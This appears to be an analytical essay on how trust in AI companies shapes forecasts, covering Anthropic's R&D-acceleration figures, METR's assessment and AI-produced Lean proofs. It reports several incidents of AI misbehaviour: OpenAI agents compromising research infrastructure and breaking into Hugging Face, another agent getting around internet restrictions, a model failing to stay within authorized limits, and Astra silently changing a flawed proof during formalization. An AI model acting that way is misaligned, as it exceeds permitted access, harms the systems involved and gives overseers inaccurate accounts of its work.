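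A tester then confirms the claim. Both think an unreliable tester would do so half the time. Clara's trust in the tester is 80%, so in Bovens and Hartmann's model the confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 9 for her. David's result depends on whether he shares that trust:

| | Clara | David, 80% trust in the tester | David, 10% trust in the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
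| After the announcement | 70% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| After the confirmation | 95% | 81% | 37% |

If David trusts the tester as much as Clara does, the gap between them shrinks from 37.5 points to 14. If he thinks the tester depends too much on Anthropic and gives it only 10% trust, his ratio is 1.22 and the gap grows to 58 points. With these numbers, the test brings them closer only if his trust in the tester is above about 48%. His trust could fall below that just because he shares Transformer's doubts about the tester's methods, even if he thinks the tester is honest.

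David should trust the tester more if it publishes something the company wouldn't like. Which results the company would dislike depends on how he interprets the original warning. If he thinks Anthropic uses alarm as advertising, a frightening test result looks like more advertising. AISI's report that Mythos failed the second simulation and might not get past real defenses is more useful to him because it makes the model look less formidable.

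Suppose he thinks a reliable tester would publish caveats like these half the time and an unreliable one 10% of the time. His trust then rises from 10% to 36%, and the same confirmation takes him to 50% instead of 37%. He would still be 45 points below Clara, so one candid report wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

Some evidence doesn't require David to trust AISI or METR, because the people who maintain a piece of software can check for themselves whether a reported flaw is real. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos on par with elite security researchers, while curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. David might discount Mozilla's praise because it was working with Anthropic, but that gives him no reason to discount the flaws Mozilla fixed.

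## Company figures on how much AI research is done by AI

Many forecasts of transformative AI within a few years depend on AI speeding up AI research, but nobody outside Anthropic can count how much of the company's research Claude now does. Curl's maintainer, by contrast, could check for himself whether the flaws Mythos reported were real. For most of 2026 the public had little evidence of the speed-up except the companies' own statements. In November METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's public report had understated the speed-up.

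### What the published figures count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the proportion of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figures include scripts and experimental code. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson's company-wide range of 70% to 90%, along with a claim by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, that AI wrote all of his code. All these figures could be accurate, but they measure different things, so they can't be read together as a trend.

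Writing most of the code is also very different from doing most of the research. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that shows why. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s,

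overall speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.7. To double the pace, AI has to speed up at least half the work. The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, which isn't quite right, because faster coding lets them try things they would otherwise have skipped. But Anthropic has already run into a limit set by slower tasks, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

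In September Anthropic published a broader measure, which found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the measure uses a scale Epoch AI devised, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

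Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A Claude model might overrate Claude's work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The jump from 1% to 26% may also be partly due to the index dividing a continuous scale into steps. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved a lot of it to AL4 at once. This could happen again, since about two-thirds of the work is now at AL3.

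OpenAI announced a milestone instead of a percentage. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and then judged for itself whether it had met it.

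The post also reports that OpenAI's research organization uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not that the agents could replace three researchers. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

### Less flattering evidence

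Both companies published details that weaken their headline claims. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and these tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in its definition of an intern. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments than ever, but the company notes that its computing power has also grown a lot.

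Anthropic's results are best where someone else has set the goal. In one test, a model has to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (Anthropic warns that this doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up.)

In a test of research judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what to do next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic put the second result in a footnote. Someone who saw only the chart of the first result could conclude that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers,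 which the company doesn't claim.

The little outside evidence available shows a similar pattern. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, but the results suggest that the remaining weakness is in judging what counts as a good result, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure.

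Employees' estimates of their own productivity are probably the least reliable internal figures. In March, the median answer among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, staff using the best internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, and its own 2025 experiment supports that view. In that experiment, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 programmers thought AI had cut the time they needed by 20% when it had actually added 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much AI helps now, but people may still be bad at judging it.

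### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors). In August, Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2.

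METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

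Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent from August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before:

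| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same question, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that would mean it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level without AI. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists more of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster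 by comparison.

Much of the evidence comes from models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that a reader who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Anthropic supplied the scores for the unreleased models, so someone who doubts Anthropic could doubt METR's result while accepting that METR did its work honestly.

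In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a stronger conclusion from the findings, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

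### Which way a company would lean

People who distrust AI companies usually suspect them of exaggerating their progress, and Anthropic had a motive to do so. It was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors would pay more for a company whose product was improving itself. KSL says the offering could be the largest ever. Fast progress also attracts recruits. Some critics think companies exaggerate the danger too. TechCentral.ie reports that White House officials and others in the industry accuse Anthropic of using worst-case scenarios to slow its rivals.

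But a company can also gain by understating its progress. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold, it would have had to provide the security and monitoring it had promised. A frank account might also lead to regulation, or show competitors which methods work. METR has now found that Anthropic publicly understated the speed-up. This is one case, and METR didn't accuse the company of lying, but it suggests that the likely direction of bias depends on what a figure is for. A forecaster might suspect exaggeration in a figure meant to impress investors, and understatement in one that decides whether a company must keep a burdensome promise.

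When a company denies that its progress has sped up, forecasters who distrust it end up thinking faster progress is more likely than those who trust it do, which is the reverse of the usual effect. Suppose that in August, Clara and David each thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress had already doubled in speed, and the company then said it hadn't. Both thought an unreliable company would deny it 90% of the time, whether or not it was true. Clara has 80% trust in Anthropic, so her estimate drops to 7%. David has only 10% trust, so his drops to 28%. David would be inconsistent if he ignored Anthropic's boasts in June because he distrusts it, then quoted its August denial as proof that nothing much was happening.

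METR's finding embarrassed Anthropic because of its safety commitments, but may have helped the company because it was about to sell shares. It's therefore hard to say whether Anthropic would have wanted to suppress the finding, so its decision to let METR publish isn't clear evidence of honesty. METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic is more convincing. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

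### Whether the pauses of 2026 show sincerity

People rarely admit something damaging unless it is true, so statements against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. Courts sometimes accept second-hand testimony about such admissions for the same reason. Stopping work costs a company money, as holding back Mythos may have done, so it should be better evidence of the company's sincerity than a warning is.

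Suppose Clara and David both think there is a 30% chance that OpenAI's leaders sincerely regard their newest models as dangerous. If sincere leaders would issue a public warning 80% of the time and insincere ones 50% of the time, a warning raises their estimate to 41%. If sincere leaders would pause training 30% of the time and insincere ones only 5% of the time, a pause raises it to 72%. A pause is stronger evidence because its likelihood ratio is 6, compared with 1.6 for a warning, even though both kinds of leaders would pause less often than they would warn.

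On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure during the episode in which they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late September it paused more work after another agent got around its internet restrictions, and it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

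A skeptic can reply that OpenAI had little choice. After a break-in at another company, customers, lawyers and politicians would have expected a response, even if OpenAI's leaders thought the danger was exaggerated. If insincere leaders in that position would pause 50% of the time and sincere ones 60%, the pause raises Clara's and David's estimate that the leaders are sincere only from 30% to 34%. Shelving GPT-6.1 looks more voluntary, but a product that ignores its instructions is hard to sell, and ARC Prize listed a result for GPT-6.2 within about seven weeks of the news.

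OpenAI's own figures also suggest that its restrictions slowed its research less than "pause" implies. The July shutdown sharply reduced computing for reinforcement learning, but when OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra on August 7, its researchers moved most of the work to other models. The following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of total computing, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

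OpenAI didn't have to publish this figure, which makes its safety measures look like less of a sacrifice than readers would have assumed. The figure may therefore be a better example of a statement against interest than the pause itself. The same applies to the share of tasks that needed human help. A company that only wanted to impress readers would probably have left both out, though neither disclosure proves that OpenAI's other figures are right.

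The pauses suggest that OpenAI worried about controlling its agents. It could have had that worry even if the agents contributed little to research, so the pauses don't show how much research AI does. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in June when it argued for having the option of a coordinated pause. But Anthropic said it would take part only if other leading developers also stopped in a way it could verify. That condition may be sensible, but it means Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the statement, which should count only as a warning.

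### How far inside checking has gone

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside check so far of how much AI speeds up a company's research, but readers can see only part of it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and the report discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is plausible, but a company would also say it if the evidence were weak. METR saw the evidence and still reached its conclusion, so weak evidence seems a less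 likely explanation to anyone who trusts METR.

METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its own findings depended on the removed material. This is an improvement on the antidepressant trials, where doctors often didn't know a report was missing. The public still has to rely on METR's judgment, more than METR itself thinks is ideal.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic pledged in September to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access to its systems and data comparable to its own employees'. OpenAI promised to match this. McCandlish described METR's assessment as separate from the program, so METR's report isn't evidence that either company has kept its pledge. He also said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its speed-up, including where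 it stands against its safety policy.

Embedded evaluators could check the 26% figure fairly easily by having people rate a random sample of the work records without seeing Claude's ratings, then comparing the two sets of ratings. They would need access to the system that attributes lines to Claude to check the 80% code figure. Neither check requires publishing anything that would help a competitor. The cause of the speed-up is harder to check, because the evidence that would convince outsiders might also help rivals.

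Auditors have a narrower job than evaluators. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in late September provides for an outside auditor to examine their internal controls, but it is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court. Illinois has an audit law, and a legal duty is harder for a company to drop than a pledge when the results become awkward. But an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures and counted correctly without asking whether it was measuring the right thing. An accurate count of the lines of code Claude wrote, for example, wouldn't show how much faster the research is going.

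## OpenAI's mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

Readers have to trust METR's account of most of what it saw inside Anthropic. A mathematical proof doesn't require this kind of trust if its author writes it in a form that a computer can check. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, and later a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and released code that let outsiders check them. People soon argued mostly about what exactly the proofs established and how the companies had obtained them.

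### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small core piece of code, accepts a proof only if every step follows from basic axioms and earlier steps. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" that arises because mathematicians rely on far more results than they can check themselves.

Few people used to write proofs in Lean because it took so long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had planned a five-year project to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that AI then did it in 11 days.

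Lean has had bugs, like any software. But programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

A mistake in the theorem's statement is harder to guard against. Someone has to translate the problem into Lean, and Lean checks the proof only against that translation. If the translator accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, for example, the theorem applies to no numbers and Lean will accept a trivial proof of it. So experts still have to read the statement, although they don't have to check the proof.

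### From the Erdős retraction to Navier–Stokes

OpenAI had already embarrassed itself with a mathematical claim. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, one of its vice presidents, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, which is useful but isn't what Weil had claimed. He deleted the post. Lean wouldn't have caught this mistake, because it doesn't check whether a proof is new.

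On September 8, 2026, OpenAI claimed a much bigger result, a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that an unreleased model proved that it can. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time.

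The first doubts were about whether a proof existed. OpenAI had described the result to reporters on a call, and Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) contrasted this with two mathematicians who had just published related results with Lean code. The complaint was fair but short-lived, because OpenAI's post of the same day included a written proof and a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. De Moura says members of the Lean community also ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. Three days after the announcement, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled."

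Some mathematicians still questioned whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. The official description lists four results that would win the prize, and the two that involve a breakdown allow an outside force. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out when they state the problem because they had assumed it made no difference. OpenAI's theorem includes a force, so it qualifies under the official wording, but the version without one remained open.

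### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The two mathematicians were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but worked with Buckmaster privately. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and then used the same method on Navier–Stokes.

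OpenAI agrees with part of this. It says it began work on September 1 after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and later realized that the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. But it denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem very differently from Buckmaster and Alpöge, but that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed and already published that method, so the similarity is weak evidence of copying.

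The pair had also kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In September OpenAI wrote that it thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported a firmer denial in November, saying an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way." Both statements could be honest if OpenAI investigated in between. But only OpenAI can see its training data, so outsiders have to decide whether to believe it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

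### Two proofs of one theorem

In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that OpenAI's Lean code and its written paper don't contain the same proof. It begins with a simple case. The three mathematicians gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a bad proof of it. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, while the original expression is 1. They asked Astra to translate this proof into Lean. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and returned a valid proof of the theorem.

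The same thing can happen whenever an AI keeps revising its translation of a proof until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, so an AI that finds an error in the original proof has an incentive to work around it.

Bastounis and colleagues found two clear mismatches between the written proof in OpenAI's paper and the Lean version. One step of the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker statement. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it are different. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean check is no evidence that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct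 proofs.

OpenAI says its agents finished the proof in about 88 hours and that Astra then took 17 hours to formalize it. The theorem holds even if Astra repaired gaps in the agents' written argument during formalization, but such gaps would matter to forecasters. If the written argument is sound, AI can now reason correctly for over a hundred pages without a machine to correct it. If it had gaps, AI may still need a strict checker, which most jobs don't have. Experts would have to read the paper to find out which is true.

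### Yang–Mills and the physicists' committee

OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. It said its model had proved the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, in any number of dimensions. It also claimed a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It published the AI's output for these two results.

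The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, and didn't publish it. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), from the Columbia University mathematician's blog, notes that even the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results called for the proof to be published immediately.

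The committee concentrated on the weak point of any Lean proof, which is whether the definitions and the problem statement match the usual ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on November 3 that they were checking this. On November 10 they said they were satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint, and still withheld it.

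In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues said that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. Checking only that the Lean proof was valid would have caught neither problem. On November 25 the committee released all the remaining material, which also covers theories beyond pure Yang–Mills, and marked it as unassessed.

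Peter Woit thinks OpenAI's claim is still misleading. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official problem description, which excludes "weak-existence" unless the solver also establishes other properties, such as the mass gap. He says OpenAI has proved only this weaker kind of existence. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it doesn't show that the construction leads to a unique theory in infinite space. But Edward Witten, who wrote the official description with committee member Arthur Jaffe, calls the proof a "very important milestone." The two sides disagree about what "existence" should require, which a proof checker can't decide.

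Woit's complaint about the rest of the announcement is easier to assess. OpenAI described one of the other theories as a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. The committee's reports on this material are incomplete, so the confidence warranted for pure Yang–Mills does not extend to the larger claim.

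### The November claims

The next two claims came from outside OpenAI. On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. On the same day he and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper in which they claimed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force.

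Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a record of his checks, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated them without finding an error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

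This check was cleaner than the one for Yang–Mills because Alpöge didn't have to supply the theorem's statement himself. Experts had already examined the statement in Mathlib, so no one could suspect him of choosing an easier theorem.

| Claim | Who made it | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breaks down with an outside force | OpenAI | Passed independent Lean checkers; Clay is reviewing it |
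| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI | Accepted by the committee; Woit disputes that it meets the prize's definition |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Navier–Stokes breaks down without an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Not checked by outsiders as of November 22; a data file needed for a key step was missing |

The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22, as unwire.hk noted in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require a published solution, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't mean that the institute doubts the proof.

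### What a verified proof leaves to trust

De Moura thinks the remaining distrust of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is mostly ethical and concerns accusations such as data theft. But some of the distrust concerns facts that would matter even to a forecaster with no moral objection to OpenAI.

The finished proof doesn't show how far OpenAI's agents would have got without human help. OpenAI's post is fairly open about that help. Its researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. After the agents solved the Euler problem, the researchers moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, much as a good research manager would. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge also directed Claude's search for about six weeks. He gives Claude much of the credit, writing that it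 "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Readers have only his word for this too, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

The cost is also hard to check. Stan reports that OpenAI put it in the millions of dollars. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens. At Anthropic's price of $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, those tokens would cost a customer about $16 million, so OpenAI's figure is plausible. Unless the price falls quickly, an AI that needs this much computing for one result is a long way from replacing ordinary researchers.

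Even a large number of correct proofs could be misleading if OpenAI reported selectively and its model failed on many more problems of similar difficulty. OpenAI says it tried every open Millennium problem, a few other important problems and a set of easier ones, but the only easier one it names is the Euler problem that its agents solved. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts in October with claimed solutions to other problems. The Erdős test in which Astra solved two of 68 problems is more informative about how often models fail, because outsiders chose the problems and counted the failures. However, it used a weaker model and allowed only $300 per problem.

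Even complete success in mathematics might be weak evidence of ability in other work. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Head Topics that the Yang–Mills proof had a fixed target, a known strategy and a computer that could check each line. Tadeusz Balaban developed that strategy in the 1980s. Witten sees no such starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off." The Navier–Stokes proof also used an approach that people had introduced. This objection is harder to make about the Riemann proof, which nobody had come close to finding. But Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of it, and until mathematicians do, they can't say how new its ideas are.

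### A skeptic's update

Suppose Clara and David each thought there was a 5% chance that OpenAI had a valid proof about Navier–Stokes. Clara thinks there is an 80% chance that the company is reliable, and David thinks there is a 10% chance. Both think an unreliable company would announce a proof 90% of the time whether or not it had one. After the announcement, Clara's estimate rises to 22% and David's to 6%.

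Then Lean accepts the proof, and experts confirm that it proves the right statement. Suppose a valid proof would pass this test 95% of the time and a false one 0.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 950, which raises Clara's probability that the proof is valid to 99.6% and David's to 98%. Their difference in trust now barely matters, because neither needs OpenAI's word for the test result. David's trust in OpenAI rises only from 10% to 11% in this model, because an unreliable company would also announce a real proof.

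Their timelines are another matter. Both still give a 30% chance that AI will do most intellectual work by 2030. They accept the theorem, but what they learn from it depends on OpenAI's account of how its agents found it. Suppose they agree on how likely OpenAI would be to publish a verified proof with an account like this one:

| | If the forecast is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is reliable | 0.3 | 0.1 |
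| OpenAI is unreliable | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The numbers in the second row are higher because an unreliable company would give the same account even if people had done much of the work. For Clara, the probability of the evidence is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the forecast is right and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 if it is wrong. The ratio is 2, which raises her probability for the forecast from 30% to 46%. David's figures are 0.57 and 0.46, a ratio of 1.24, which raises his from 30% to 35%. They are now 11 points apart on the forecast, even though they started at the same probability and agree about the theorem.

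Even with no trust in OpenAI, David would rise slightly, to 34%, because a verified proof of this difficulty is some evidence of progress however much help the agents had. Both forecasters would rise to 56% if outsiders with access to the prompts and logs convinced them that OpenAI's account was accurate. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster the prompts. In a better test, outside mathematicians would choose the problems and the budget in advance, and every attempt would be published, including the failures.

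## Whether trust in AI companies explains forecasters' disagreement

Clara and David ended up 11 points apart on the same forecast because they trusted OpenAI to different degrees. Real forecasters disagree much more widely, by 20 years or more, and most of that disagreement would probably remain if they all trusted AI companies equally.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions that AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) made in April and May. The Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert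 gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The typical expert therefore sees roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of it happening by 2050.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress, provided nobody deliberately slows it down. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's dates have moved in both directions. In January its members did not expect AI to program autonomously until the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). By April, the AI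 Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved a similar forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The newsletter thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Company leaders usually announce goals or trends without giving probabilities. Sam Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail completely, HotNews.ro reports. Google's Sergey Brin said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill," according to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors can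 sue over false statements in such a filing, so it deserves more weight than a podcast remark. But companies also tend to list every risk they can think of in these filings.

| Forecaster | What AI will be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
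| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
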